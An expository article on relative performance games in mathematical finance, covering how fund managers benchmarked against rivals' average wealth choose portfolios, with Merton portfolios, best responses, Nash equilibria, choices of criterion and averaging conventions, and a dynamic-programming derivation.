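# Fund managers benchmarked against the average of their rivals: best responses and Nash equilibria

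## Managers judged against each other: the setting and the tools

Relative performance games are models in mathematical finance in which several fund managers trade over the same period and each manager's utility depends on how his or her final wealth compares with that of the others. In standard portfolio theory, a single investor chooses how much stock to hold based on the stock's prospects and his or her own appetite for risk. A manager with a relative performance concern, who cares about rivals' wealth as well as his or her own, must also take into account what the rivals hold. Mathematicians have studied these games since about 2010, following some early work in the late 1990s.

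Two managers each run a fund of 100 million. The first holds 40 million in stock, the second holds 80 million, and both keep the rest in cash. Each earns a bonus that grows with their fund's lead over the other at the end of the year, and new clients tend to pick the fund that is ahead. If the stock rises by 10%, the first manager makes 4 million and the second makes 8 million, so the first trails by 4 million despite making a profit. If the stock falls by 10%, the first loses 4 million and the second loses 8 million, so the first leads by 4 million. Relative to the second fund, the first manager's portfolio is therefore a 40 million bet against the stock. If the second manager also held 40 million in stock, the stock's return would not affect the gap between them. Neither manager can therefore identify the best portfolio without knowing or guessing the other's.

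The incentives in this example are ordinary. Anthropelos, Geng and Zariphopoulou (2020), in *Competition in fund management and forward relative performance criteria*, list reputation, cash inflows, pay and promotion among the things that depend on relative performance, and Lacker and Soret (2019) treat it as well established that a fund which beats its rivals tends to attract more money later. In the basic models, no client money arrives during the trading period, so future inflows matter only as a reason for managers to care about the gap between themselves and their rivals. These models also mostly leave out prizes for rank alone, which jump when one fund overtakes another, because a reward that varies smoothly with the gap is far easier to analyse.

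### An index is not a rival

Many managers have a stock index as their benchmark. One manager's choice of portfolio does not change the index, and a manager who wants no risk of falling behind can buy it. A benchmark made up of other managers is harder to deal with, because they are choosing portfolios too, perhaps with their rival in mind.

Peer benchmarks are common in practice. *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* (Evans, Gómez and colleagues, 2023) uses hand-collected pay disclosures from 1,043 US domestic equity funds for 2006 to 2012. For the relative part of the manager's bonus, 21% of the funds used only a peer benchmark, 29% used only an index and 50% used both, so about 71% tied pay at least partly to peers. US rules require a fund to show investors its results against a broad market index, but the fund's adviser can choose a different benchmark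 for the manager's bonus. The sample covers one country and one kind of fund. Evans and colleagues did not have the contracts themselves or the sums paid, so the 71% is a poor measure of how much peers matter to a given manager.

Models also differ in what managers know about their rivals. In the model of Evans and colleagues, peers have private information, so no manager can hedge fully against them. Most games in the mathematical literature instead assume that all managers see the same market information and one another's strategies. Anthropelos and colleagues call this shared access "rather stringent" but adopt it too.

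### The market, and a manager with no rivals

The standard description of a stock price S is

dS/S = μ dt + σ dW.

Over a short time dt, the stock's return has a predictable part, μ dt, and a random part, σ dW. The drift μ is the expected return per year, and the volatility σ sets the size of the random shocks. W is a Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of adding up many small independent coin tosses. The arithmetic uses a market with one stock and cash that earns no interest. The stock has μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, so its expected return is 5% a year, with a standard deviation of about 20%.

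A manager who holds an amount π in this stock has wealth X that changes by

dX = π (μ dt + σ dW).

This portfolio is self-financing, meaning there are no deposits or withdrawals, so wealth changes only through gains and losses on the stock. If π stands for a fraction of wealth instead of an amount, the right-hand side is multiplied by X. A fraction above 1 means the manager borrows to buy stock, which the basic models freely allow.

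A utility function U gives a number to each possible final wealth, and the manager picks the portfolio with the highest expected utility. Two families cover nearly all the explicit results in the field. Exponential utility is

U(x) = −exp(−x/δ),

and power utility is

U(x) = x^(1−1/δ) / (1−1/δ),

with log x taking its place when δ = 1. In both, δ is the risk tolerance, the inverse of risk aversion. For exponential utility δ is an amount of money, and the manager views a gamble over one million in the same way whether the fund is large or small. For power utility δ is a pure number, and what stays the same is the manager's view of a gamble over, say, 1% of the fund.

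How much stock should a manager hold who ignores rivals? With exponential utility and a constant amount π in the stock, the gain over one year follows a normal distribution with mean πμ and variance π²σ². For a normal gain, exponential utility has a convenient property: the gamble is worth exactly as much to the manager as a sure gain equal to the mean minus the variance divided by 2δ. That sure gain is

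πμ − π²σ²/(2δ).

The first term grows in proportion to π and the second with its square, so beyond some point more stock makes the manager worse off. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π = δμ/σ².

This is the Merton portfolio, named after Robert Merton, who founded the continuous-time theory. The manager gains nothing by varying π over the year, because the stock's return distribution is the same every day and the risk appetite of a manager with exponential utility does not change with wealth. With power utility, the same quadratic expression gives a sure rate of growth, so the same formula gives the fraction of wealth to hold in stock.

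With μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2 the ratio μ/σ² is 1.25. Three managers trade in this market, with risk tolerances 1, 2 and 3:

| Manager | Risk tolerance δ | Merton portfolio | Equivalent sure gain per year | Average Merton portfolio of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.03125 | 3.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.0625 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.09375 | 1.875 |

Under exponential utility these positions are amounts of money, in millions if δ is in millions. Under power utility they are multiples of the fund's own wealth, so manager 3 would be very heavily in debt. The figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since no ordinary mutual fund could hold 3.75 times its assets in stock.

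Manager 1 would be worse off copying a bolder rival in this market. Taking manager 2's position of 2.5 would lower manager 1's equivalent sure gain from 0.03125 to exactly zero, the same as holding cash. Taking manager 3's position would lower it to −0.09375.

### Best response and equilibrium

Now suppose the three managers compete, each with a competition weight θ of 0.5. The average wealth of the others then counts against a manager half as much as the manager's own wealth counts in favour. If all three still hold their Merton amounts, manager 1 has 1.25 in stock, while half of the others' average holding is 1.5625. On balance, manager 1 therefore gains when the stock falls, even though the stock has a positive drift, so the Merton amount can hardly be manager 1's best choice.

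A best response is the policy that maximises one manager's expected utility while the rivals' policies stay fixed. The manager's problem is well posed even if the rivals' policies are poor, for example because they hold too much stock or none at all. Anthropelos and colleagues call the interaction passive when the manager takes the rivals' policies as given, and competitive when the managers respond to one another.

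For the competitive case the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to all the rest. Write Jᵢ for manager i's expected utility, which depends on everybody's policy. The policies π̂₁, …, π̂ₙ form a Nash equilibrium if, for every manager i and every policy πᵢ that i could use instead,

Jᵢ(π̂₁, …, π̂ᵢ, …, π̂ₙ) ≥ Jᵢ(π̂₁, …, πᵢ, …, π̂ₙ).

Bäuerle and Göll's *Nash equilibria for relative investors via no-arbitrage arguments* (2021) describes the standard way to find a Nash equilibrium before using a different one. The first step is to solve each manager's problem with the other managers' strategies held fixed. This is ordinary portfolio optimisation with an unusual target, and it gives each manager's optimal strategy as a function of the others'. The second step is to find strategies that satisfy all of these functions at once. This is a fixed-point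 problem, and it may have no solution, or more than one.

In these games, managers affect each other only through the comparison at the end. Frei and dos Reis (2011), in *A financial market with interacting investors*, make what they call the usual assumption, that the market is too big for the managers' trades to affect prices. Each manager's wealth therefore depends on their own trades and on the stock, and no manager can take money from another.

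The games also depend on which assets each manager can trade. In a common market every manager can buy every stock, while under asset specialisation each manager trades only their own stock or asset class. Anthropelos and colleagues collect the reasons given for specialising: familiarity with a sector, the cost of learning about new stocks, trading and liquidity costs, and dislike of unknown odds. The main reason they mention for investing in common assets is the wish to attract client money. A manager in a common market can hedge by buying whatever the rivals hold, which matches their gains and losses, but a specialist can follow the rivals only as far as the stocks move together.

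The usual model of specialised stocks therefore splits the random part of each return in two:

dSᵢ/Sᵢ = μᵢ dt + νᵢ dWᵢ + σᵢ dB.

The common noise B affects every manager's stock, while the own noise Wᵢ affects only manager i's stock. The small market above is the special case in which there is no own noise and all managers trade the same stock.

### From a moving target to a game

The history starts with Browne (1999), *Beating a moving target*, which asked how an investor should trade to outperform a benchmark that moves at random and that nobody in the model controls. In one of its problems, a manager gets a bonus for beating the S&P 500 by a set percentage, loses the job for falling short of it by another, and wants to maximise the chance that the bonus comes first. Browne tracked the ratio of the investor's wealth to the benchmark. If the benchmark contains a shock that no traded stock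 shares, as inflation does, part of the ratio's risk is beyond the investor's control.

The optimal portfolio in Browne's solution has two parts. With one stock and no interest, let b be the benchmark's sensitivity to the stock's shocks W. The fraction of wealth in stock is then

b/σ + (risk tolerance) × (μ − σb)/σ².

The first part follows the benchmark as closely as the stock allows, and the second is the investor's own bet. In the small market with b = 0.1, the first part puts half of wealth in the stock, and the second adds 0.75 times wealth for each unit of risk tolerance. An investor with tolerance 2 therefore invests 2.0 times wealth, below the Merton fraction of 2.5. An investor with tolerance 1 invests 1.25 times wealth, the same as with no benchmark. The definition of risk tolerance depends on the objective. Under power utility, it is the investor's δ. In the race between bonus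 and dismissal, it is also a constant, but it depends on the parameters of the stock and the benchmark and not on the two thresholds.

Browne noticed that the benchmark could be the wealth of another investor who trades the same stocks at fixed proportions, but set this case aside as "much less interesting" for his purposes. It became central to the later field once the other investor could also choose a strategy. Browne (2000), in *Stochastic Differential Portfolio Games*, moved in that direction with two investors and a single payoff that depends on both wealths, which one investor tries to maximise and the other to minimise. In one version, each tries to beat the other's return by a given percentage before the other does the same. The solutions are trivial if the two investors' opportunities are perfectly correlated. The game is zero-sum, so whatever helps one player hurts the other equally.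 This fits fund managers poorly, because they also care about wealth for its own sake and can all have a good year together.

Espinosa and Touzi (2010), in a talk on 26 June titled *Optimal investment under relative performance concerns*, dropped the zero-sum payoff and posed the problem in the form that became standard. N managers, each with their own utility and set of permitted investments, compare their wealth with the average of the others, and the task is to find a Nash equilibrium. In the full paper, which has the same title, Espinosa and Touzi (2015) studied when such an equilibrium exists and is unique, and how competition affects the risk of the market as a whole.

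The papers were not published in the order in which the work was done. Frei and dos Reis, whose article appeared four years before the full paper, already credit Espinosa's doctoral thesis with an existence result for markets whose coefficients are not random. They asked whether an equilibrium still exists when drift and volatility are random and managers face different trading limits. In *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria* (2017, journal version 2019), Lacker and Zariphopoulou looked for explicit equilibria among managers with different tolerances and different stocks. They considered both a finite number of managers and the limit of infinitely many, known as a mean-field game. They concentrated on constant equilibria, in which each manager's position stays fixed, either as an amount or as a fraction of wealth.

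Later work has mostly relaxed one assumption at a time. Lacker and Soret let investors consume during the investment period as well as accumulate wealth. Anthropelos and colleagues dropped the fixed end date and the assumption that a manager knows in advance how the market and the competitor will behave. Two papers from 2025 continue in these directions. *How much should we care about what others know?* studies managers who receive signals about coming price jumps, and *Optimal investment and consumption under forward utilities with relative performance concerns* combines consumption with preferences that have no fixed end date.

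## Choosing how utility depends on rivals' wealth

A utility function takes a single number, so the modeller has to combine a manager's own final wealth and the rivals' wealth into one. Several formulas look reasonable but lead to different portfolios. In much of the literature, modellers have chosen a formula mainly because it makes the problem mathematically solvable.

### Difference or ratio

Let X be a manager's own final wealth and A the average final wealth of the others. The additive criterion is the expected value of

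U(X − θA),

where θ is the competition weight, between 0 and 1. Espinosa and Touzi wrote the quantity inside the brackets in a longer form,

(1 − θ)X + θ(X − A),

which is the same number but makes θ easier to read. A share 1 − θ of the manager's concern goes to wealth for its own sake and a share θ to the gap. A manager who ends with 110 million against an average of 120 million, with θ = 0.5, scores 55 − 5 = 50.

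θ is also a rate of exchange. If the rivals' average rises by 1 million, the manager needs θ million more to be as well off as before. At θ = 0 the rivals drop out and the manager is back with the Merton portfolio. At θ = 1 only the gap matters, so among funds of equal size a year in which everyone loses half their money is as good as a year in which nobody loses anything.

The multiplicative criterion divides where the additive one subtracts:

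U(X / A^θ), with X / A^θ = X^(1−θ) · (X/A)^θ.

Own wealth X and relative wealth X/A again have weights 1 − θ and θ, but here the weights are exponents. A 1% rise in the rivals' average A therefore cancels a rise of about θ% in the manager's own wealth.

The choice between the additive and multiplicative criteria matters most when funds differ in size. Suppose a fund of 100 million competes with one of 1,000 million, θ is 0.5, and both earn 10%. The small fund gains 10 million and the large one 100 million. Under the additive criterion, the small fund's score changes by 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40, so its manager is much worse off despite matching the rival's return. Under the multiplicative criterion, both managers' scores rise by 4.9%. Tanana (2023), in *Relative performance criteria of multiplicative form in complete markets*, describes the multiplicative criterion as comparing rates of return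 and the additive one as comparing absolute wealth. Clients usually compare funds by return, which is a good argument for the multiplicative criterion unless the funds are of similar size.

In practice the choice of utility function has usually settled the matter. Exponential utility accepts negative numbers, and X − θA can be negative. Power utility needs positive numbers, and a ratio of two positive wealths is always positive. Each pairing also lets the rivals' part split off as a separate factor:

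exp(−(X − θA)/δ) = exp(−X/δ) · exp(θA/δ),

(X / A^θ)^(1−1/δ) = X^(1−1/δ) · A^(−θ(1−1/δ)).

The manager controls the first factor and takes the second as given, though the two are correlated if the manager and the rivals hold related stocks. *Competitive optimal portfolio selection in a non-Markovian financial market* (2024) covers both of these pairings, as do many other papers.

Even if a modeller chooses a pairing for convenience, the choice affects how managers behave in the model. Under the additive criterion with any risk-averse utility, an extra unit of money is worth more to a manager when the rivals have done well. With exponential utility, δ = 2 and θ = 0.5, each extra unit of A multiplies the value of the manager's next unit of money by about 1.28. Under the multiplicative criterion with power utility, the effect depends on risk tolerance. If the rivals' average doubles and θ is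 0.5, the value of the next unit rises by 41% for a manager with δ = 0.5 and falls by about 21% for one with δ = 3. Lacker and Zariphopoulou accordingly found that competition always raises stock holdings in their exponential model, while in their power model it raises some managers' holdings and lowers those of others.

Log utility is the boundary case, where the multiplicative score is log X − θ log A. The manager cannot influence the second term, so the best portfolio is the same as with no rivals. A study of competition among log investors therefore has to use something other than the ratio.

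### Arithmetic or geometric mean

When utility depends on the ratio, nearly all the explicit results use the geometric mean G instead of A. For n − 1 rivals, G is the (n − 1)th root of the product of their wealths, so log G is the mean of their log wealths. If rival k starts with xₖ and earns the log return rₖ, final wealth is xₖ·exp(rₖ), and G is the geometric mean of the starting wealths times the exponential of the average log return. The starting wealths only multiply the score by a constant, which doesn't change any decision under power utility, so the benchmark matters only through the rivals' average log return.

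That interpretation is reasonable, but Lacker and Zariphopoulou say they use the geometric mean "largely for its tractability". Lacker and Soret give the same reason in *Many-player games of optimal consumption and investment under relative performance criteria* (2019).

The geometric mean falls sharply when one fund does very badly. If two rivals both start with 100 and end with 50 and 200, their geometric mean is 100 and their arithmetic mean is 125. If they end with 1 and 200, the arithmetic mean is still 100.5, but the geometric mean is about 14. One fund's near-collapse therefore makes the benchmark very easy for all the others to beat, but clients are unlikely to judge those funds by such a low standard.

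To see what the geometric mean buys, take manager 1 in the small market and let managers 2 and 3 hold their Merton fractions, 2.5 and 3.75. The log wealth of a fund that keeps a fraction π in the stock changes by

d log X = (πμ − π²σ²/2) dt + πσ dW.

Averaging this over the two rivals gives an equation of the same kind for log G, with a constant volatility of 3.125 × 0.2 = 0.625 and a constant log drift of about −0.047. The benchmark therefore behaves like another stock with fixed coefficients. Its expected growth is 14.8% a year, slightly below the 15.6% of a single fund that held 3.125 throughout, because averaging logs lowers expected growth when the rivals' positions differ. Manager 1 can treat G as a given random quantity alongside his or her own wealth, and the standard methods apply.

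This does not hold for the arithmetic mean. The stock exposure of A is the average of 2.5 and 3.75, weighted by the two funds' current wealth. It is 3.125 when the funds are the same size and 3.33 when fund 3 is twice as large as fund 2, and fund 3 gains weight whenever the market rises. The probability distribution of tomorrow's X/A therefore depends on how wealth is divided among the rivals as well as on today's X/A, so X/A does not follow a one-dimensional stochastic differential equation. It does if all the rivals hold the same fraction in stock, but the model is usually meant for rivals whose fractions differ.

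Lacker and Zariphopoulou considered keeping the arithmetic mean and power utility by going back to the difference, X − θA, but saw a worse problem. Power utility is undefined for negative numbers, so the manager must make sure that X − θA never falls below zero, whatever the market does. At θ = 1, every manager would have to finish above the average, which is impossible. They expected these constraints to make the problem intractable or its solutions meaningless.

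This was too pessimistic for managers who share a market and have θ below 1. *Nash equilibria for relative investors via no-arbitrage arguments* solves the additive problem for a wide range of utilities, including power utility. Each manager sets aside θ times the rivals' average starting wealth to hedge against them, and invests the rest as if there were no rivals. If all funds start with 100 and θ is 0.5, each manager sets aside 50 and invests the other 50 this way. A manager with 100 whose rivals average 250 would have to set aside 125, which is impossible, so that manager's θ must be below 0.4. The poorer a manager is relative to the rivals, the lower this limit is. Matching the rivals' final wealth costs, on any date, exactly their wealth on that date, so the manager's wealth must stay above θ times their average throughout.

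Under asset specialisation, the pessimism is justified. A rival's own noise can raise that rival's wealth without limit and without affecting the price of the one stock the manager is allowed to trade. No initial wealth can therefore guarantee that X stays above θA.

### Does the average include the manager?

So far A has been the other managers' average wealth. Many papers instead average over all n managers, which shortens the formulas. Lacker and Zariphopoulou do this, although they call leaving the manager out "arguably more natural". When the average includes everyone, a manager's own gain also raises the benchmark, so an extra unit of the manager's wealth adds only 1 − θ/n to the score.

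With exponential utility the two versions are the same game with different labels. Write δ and θ for the parameters when the average leaves the manager out, and δ* and θ* when it covers everybody. The score is a weighted sum of all the wealths, and it comes out identical if each wealth has the same coefficient in both versions. Matching the coefficients gives

δ* = δ / (1 + θ/(n−1)),  θ* = θ / ((n−1)/n + θ/n).

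For the three managers with θ = 0.5, this makes θ* = 0.5/(5/6) = 0.6, and δ* is 0.8 times δ, so the tolerances 1, 2 and 3 become 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4. Manager 1 provides a check. With the others' average, the score before applying the exponential is X₁ − 0.25X₂ − 0.25X₃. With everybody's average it is

(1/0.8) · (X₁ − 0.2(X₁ + X₂ + X₃)),

which multiplies out to the same thing.

Forgetting the conversion is an easy mistake, and in small groups a noticeable one. A reader who puts θ = 0.5 and the tolerances 1, 2 and 3 directly into formulas for the all-inclusive average has in fact solved a game with a competition weight of 0.4 and tolerances 20% higher. As the group grows the two versions merge:

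| Number of managers | θ* when θ = 0.5 | δ* as a multiple of δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.947 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 0.995 |

The gap θ* − θ equals θ(1 − θ)/(n − 1 + θ), so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The gap is zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1.

*Nash equilibria for relative investors via no-arbitrage arguments* uses a third convention, dividing the sum of the other managers' wealth by n instead of n − 1. In this notation, the same three-manager game has a weight of 0.75 and the original tolerances. Weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 in three different papers can therefore describe identical managers. The weight still cannot exceed 1, which for three managers corresponds to θ = 2/3, so this convention excludes managers who care only about the gap.

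For the ratio with power utility and geometric means, the weight θ converts by the same formula as before, but the tolerance does not:

δ* = δ / (δ − (δ − 1)(1 + θ/(n−1))).

With three managers and θ = 0.5, tolerance 1 stays at 1, tolerance 2 becomes 2.67 and tolerance 3 becomes 6. The denominator is shrinking quickly here, and at δ = 5 it reaches zero. Lacker and Zariphopoulou state the condition for a valid conversion as

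(1 − 1/δ)(1 + θ/(n−1)) < 1,

which rearranges to δ < 1 + (n−1)/θ. With ten managers and the same weight the limit is 19, so in large groups it hardly matters. A manager above the limit still has a perfectly sensible problem when the average leaves him or her out. It just has no counterpart among the games with the all-inclusive average, and one has to solve it directly.

### Other ways to bring in the rivals

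Under both standard criteria, every extra million, or every extra per cent, of the rivals' average wealth counts the same. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou (2026), in *On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information*, replace θA with a general function C(A), which could give the rivals' success a large weight in good years and almost none in bad ones. They solve this case completely for exponential utility and a very large population. Their main condition is that the slope of C stays below 1 by a fixed margin, so one more unit of average wealth always takes less than one unit off the manager's score. C can also be decreasing, so the framework covers managers who benefit when their peers do well. C can depend on the whole distribution of the rivals' wealth too, but finding the solution then requires solving an equation that may not have a smooth solution.

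Souganidis and Zariphopoulou write that, apart from their own earlier work, existing papers used only two pairings, exponential utility with the difference and power utility with the ratio. This fairly describes where the explicit formulas are, but it leaves out some more general results. The no-arbitrage approach already handled the difference for general utilities, and Tanana studied the ratio for utilities outside the power family. She proved that there is exactly one equilibrium if those utilities are close enough to power utility, or if the competition weights are small and relative risk aversion is bounded.

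The comparison can also change the manager's attitude to risk. *Nash equilibria for relative investors via no-arbitrage arguments* includes a version based on prospect theory, in which managers are cautious when ahead of a weighted average of their rivals and seek risk when behind, with a limit on how far behind they may fall. *Mean-field game of mean-variance portfolio optimization with peer-based risk aversion* (2026) assumes that managers want a high mean and low variance, and lets each manager's aversion to variance depend on how their wealth compares with the population average.

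A more radical option is to take the rivals out of the utility function altogether. Bäuerle and Göll (2025), in *Relative Portfolio Optimization via a Value at Risk Based Constraint*, let each manager maximise the expected utility of his or her own wealth, subject to the condition

P(Xᵢ ≥ Σ βⱼXⱼ) ≥ αᵢ,

where the sum runs over the rivals. If every βⱼ is 1/(n−1), the manager must match the average of the others with probability at least αᵢ, say 90%. Each manager chooses αᵢ, while the weight βⱼ on rival j is the same for everyone who is compared with j. The name comes from value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a stated small probability. Earlier models put such a limit on wealth relative to a fixed threshold, and here the rivals supply the threshold.

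This is close to how a fund's mandate might read, and a probability of 90% is easier to discuss with a client than a competition weight of 0.5. The drawback is that a constraint either binds or does not, and the equilibria are all-or-nothing in the same way. Suppose two managers with log utility start with wealth 3 and 2, and the poorer one must reach 90% of the richer one's wealth with probability α. Without the constraint, both would hold the same log-optimal portfolio, which turns each unit invested into a random amount L, so they would end with 3L and 2L. The poorer manager's target is 2.7L.

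- With α = 0.2, the poorer manager ends with 2.7L in a fifth of the scenarios and pays for it with 1.825L in the others.
- With α = 0.75, meeting the target would cost at least 0.75 × 2.7 = 2.025, which is more than the manager has, and no equilibrium exists.

In the first case there are infinitely many equilibria, because a log investor does not mind which fifth of the scenarios it is. Investors with the power utilities that Bäuerle and Göll examine are more risk tolerant than log investors, and they are not indifferent. The poorer manager meets the target in bad markets, where the rival's wealth is low and matching it is cheap. The guarantee would therefore not help a client who had asked for it in the hope of sharing in the good years.

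In this example, the richer manager ignores the constraint and invests as if alone, whereas under the additive criterion with exponential utility, both managers would respond to each other. With three or more managers, Bäuerle and Göll describe the form of every equilibrium only for log utility with required probabilities that add up to at most 1. When the sum is larger, as with three managers who each require 90%, they look only for equilibria of a particular form.

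The options, with the main argument for each and its price:

| Choice | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, X − θA | Fits exponential utility; allows negative gaps | Compares money, so fund size matters |
| Ratio, X/A^θ | Compares returns; fits power utility | Rivals have no effect under log utility |
| Geometric mean | Benchmark behaves like a single stock | One failing rival drags it down |
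| Arithmetic mean with power utility | The everyday meaning of "average" | Ratio needs every rival's wealth; difference needs a common market and enough starting wealth |
| Average of the others | Own gains do not raise the benchmark | Longer formulas |
| Average of everybody | Shorter formulas | δ and θ need converting in small groups; with power utility this can fail |
| General function C(A) | Concern can vary with the rivals' success | Few explicit solutions |
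| Value-at-risk constraint | Reads like a mandate | Equilibria may be missing or infinitely many |

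## Computing a best response to rivals whose policies are fixed but need not be optimal

To find manager i's best response, fix a policy πₖ for every other manager k and look for the policy πᵢ that maximises

Jᵢ(π₁, …, πᵢ, …, πₙ) = E[−exp(−(Xᵢ − θAᵢ)/δᵢ)],

which is the additive criterion with exponential utility. Any other criterion could take its place. Manager i may choose any admissible policy. A policy is admissible if the position on each date depends only on information available by then, and if the expected total of its squared size over the period is finite. The second condition excludes schemes such as doubling the stake after every loss until a win comes.

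The rivals' policies must also be admissible, but they need not be optimal. For example, the rivals may choose their holdings at random or follow an old mandate. Manager i needs to know the rivals' holdings but not their utility functions or risk tolerances, which do not appear in Jᵢ. Only a Nash equilibrium requires the rivals to optimise as well.

### Rivals who do not respond

Anthropelos and colleagues distinguish passive models from competitive ones. In a passive model, the rivals do not adapt to the manager, though the manager may watch them closely. This fits a small fund in a large peer group reasonably well, or a fund whose rivals have restrictive mandates, but it fits two managers at one firm who want the same promotion poorly. A stock index is the extreme passive case, which Anthropelos and colleagues identify with a competition weight of 1.

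### One stock for everybody

Suppose that all managers trade the same stock, and let p be the rivals' average position, in money, on a given date. Over a short time, the manager's wealth X and the rivals' average wealth A change by

dX = π(μ dt + σ dW) and dA = p(μ dt + σ dW).

Subtracting θ times the second equation from the first gives

d(X − θA) = (π − θp)(μ dt + σ dW).

Relative wealth X − θA therefore behaves exactly like the wealth of a single investor who holds π − θp in the stock. The manager controls π, and so can give this net position any value, whatever the rivals are doing. The best value is the one that a single investor would choose, which is the Merton portfolio δμ/σ². Hence

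π = δμ/σ² + θp.

The best response is the Merton portfolio plus θ times the rivals' average position. For manager 2 in the small market, with δ = 2 and θ = 0.5, the Merton portfolio is 2.5:

| Rivals' average position p | θp | Best response | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 (all cash) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −4 (short) | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the rivals have sold borrowed stock, so they gain when its price falls. If manager 2 kept 2.5 in the stock, the net position would be 4.5, far too large for a tolerance of 2.

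The derivation does not require p to be constant. If the rivals change their positions unpredictably every day, manager 2's best response each day is 2.5 plus half of their current average. Anthropelos and colleagues call it "quite unrealistic" that classical models give the manager advance knowledge of the competitor's policy over the whole horizon. But with a common stock, constant μ and σ, and exponential utility, the manager needs to know only the rivals' current holdings.

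A manager who responds in this way is also fully protected from the rivals' trading. The equivalent sure gain in relative wealth is 0.0625 a year in every row of the table, the same as manager 2 would get without rivals. The rivals' starting wealth still affects the score.

The same substitution works for other preferences. In *Competitive optimal portfolio selection under mean-variance criterion*, Shao, Xu and Zhang (2025) treat X − θA as a single state variable for managers who want a high mean and a low variance. They fix the rivals' strategies at arbitrary admissible choices, which leaves an ordinary portfolio problem. Drift and volatility may be random in their model, and each manager has a separate stock, but one source of noise drives all the stocks. The best response again contains a term equal to θ times the rivals' average exposure to that noise, divided by the volatility of the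 manager's own stock.

The rest of the position differs from the exponential case. Applying Shao and colleagues' formula to the small market gives the manager's own bet as 1.25 times the distance between relative wealth and a target set at the start. The bet grows after losses and shrinks after gains. With a risk aversion of 1/2 and a horizon of one year, it starts at about 2.66. The manager has to commit to this plan, because a mean-variance investor who reconsidered halfway through would prefer a different one.

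With power utility and the ratio of wealths, the rivals can push the manager the other way. Anthropelos and colleagues derive a best response for a manager facing one rival who puts an arbitrary fraction β of wealth in another stock. At a zero interest rate, the manager's own fraction is

δμ₁/σ₁² + ρθ(1 − δ)(σ₂/σ₁)β,

where ρ is the correlation between the two stocks. If both trade the stock of the small market, then ρ = 1 and manager 2 should hold 2.5 − 0.5β. Against a rival who holds four times his or her wealth in stock, the best fraction is 0.5, where the exponential manager's best amount was 4.5. The factor 1 − δ changes sign at log utility, so managers with a tolerance below 1 move towards the rival's position and those above 1 move away from it.

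### What it costs to ignore the rivals

Many managers presumably do not compute best responses. For exponential utility and a common stock, the cost of this is easy to find. The equivalent sure gain is a quadratic function of the net position, with its peak at the Merton amount, so a manager who misses the best position by d loses

σ²d²/(2δ)

a year. Suppose manager 2 holds the Merton amount of 2.5 while the rivals average 4. The best response is 4.5, so d = 2 and the loss is 0.04 × 4/4 = 0.04. The equivalent sure gain falls from 0.0625 to 0.0225, and almost two thirds of the benefit of investing in stock is gone. Rivals who are short by 4 cause the same loss.

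If the rivals average 5, manager 2's net position is zero and the whole 0.0625 is lost. Above 5, a manager who ignores the rivals is in effect shorting a stock with positive drift, and would prefer a sure gain of zero.

The loss differs a good deal among the three managers. Suppose all of them start at their Merton amounts:

| Manager | Rivals' average | Best response | Yearly cost of staying at Merton | Equivalent sure gain after that cost |
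|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (δ = 1) | 3.125 | 2.8125 | 0.0488 | −0.0176 |
| 2 (δ = 2) | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0.0156 | 0.0469 |
| 3 (δ = 3) | 1.875 | 4.6875 | 0.0059 | 0.0879 |

Manager 1 is the most risk-averse and has the rivals who take the most risk. Together, these differences make the cost about eight times as high as for manager 3.

Real managers rarely know what their rivals hold today, but a rough estimate gives them most of the benefit of knowing. If manager 2 believes that the rivals average 3 when they actually average 4, the manager's position is off by only 0.5 and the resulting loss is 0.0025, which is 94% less than the loss from ignoring the rivals.

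### A separate stock for each manager

Under asset specialisation, the manager cannot buy what the rivals hold, so the net position no longer describes the risk. As before, manager i's stock has drift μᵢ, its own noise Wᵢ with volatility νᵢ, and common noise B with volatility σᵢ. In *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, Lacker and Zariphopoulou solve the best-response problem by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final date. They assume that each rival invests an arbitrary constant amount in its own stock. Their average includes the manager, but the derivation below uses the average of the others and is otherwise the same.

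**The state.** At any time t, the manager needs two numbers, own wealth x and the rivals' average wealth a. The second changes by

da = m dt + s dB + (the rivals' own noise).

Here m is the average of πₖμₖ over the rivals, and s is the average of πₖσₖ, which measures their exposure to common noise. The own-noise part has variance q² per year, where q² is the sum of πₖ²νₖ² divided by (n − 1)². The manager cannot influence a, so it is an uncontrolled state.

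**The equation.** Let V(t, x, a) be the highest expected utility that the manager can still reach from this state. Along the best policy V has no tendency to rise or fall, and along any other policy it drifts down. Written as an equation, this is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

Vₜ + max over π of [πμVₓ + ½π²(ν² + σ²)Vₓₓ + πσsVₓₐ] + mVₐ + ½(s² + q²)Vₐₐ = 0.

Subscripts on V mark partial derivatives, and μ, ν and σ without an index belong to the manager's own stock. At the final date, V(T, x, a) = −exp(−(x − θa)/δ). The Vₓₐ term appears because common noise moves x and a together, with covariance πσs. The rivals' own noise is independent of the manager's stock, so it contributes nothing to the bracket.

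**The first-order condition.** The bracket is a quadratic in π, and Vₓₓ is negative because the manager is risk averse. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π = −(μVₓ + σsVₓₐ) / ((ν² + σ²)Vₓₓ).

This is not yet an answer, since V is unknown.

**The guess.** Exponential utility suggests trying

V(t, x, a) = −f(t) exp(−(x − θa)/δ), with f(T) = 1.

Then Vₓ = −V/δ, Vₓₓ = V/δ² and Vₓₐ = −θV/δ². Every term in the first-order condition now contains V, which cancels and leaves

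π = (δμ + θσs) / (ν² + σ²).

**The check.** Putting the guess and this π back into the equation removes x and a completely. What remains is f′(t) = r f(t) for a constant r, with the solution f(t) = exp(−r(T − t)), so the guess works. The manager's equivalent sure gain per year is δr, which equals

(δμ + θσs)²/(2δ(ν² + σ²)) − θm − θ²(s² + q²)/(2δ).

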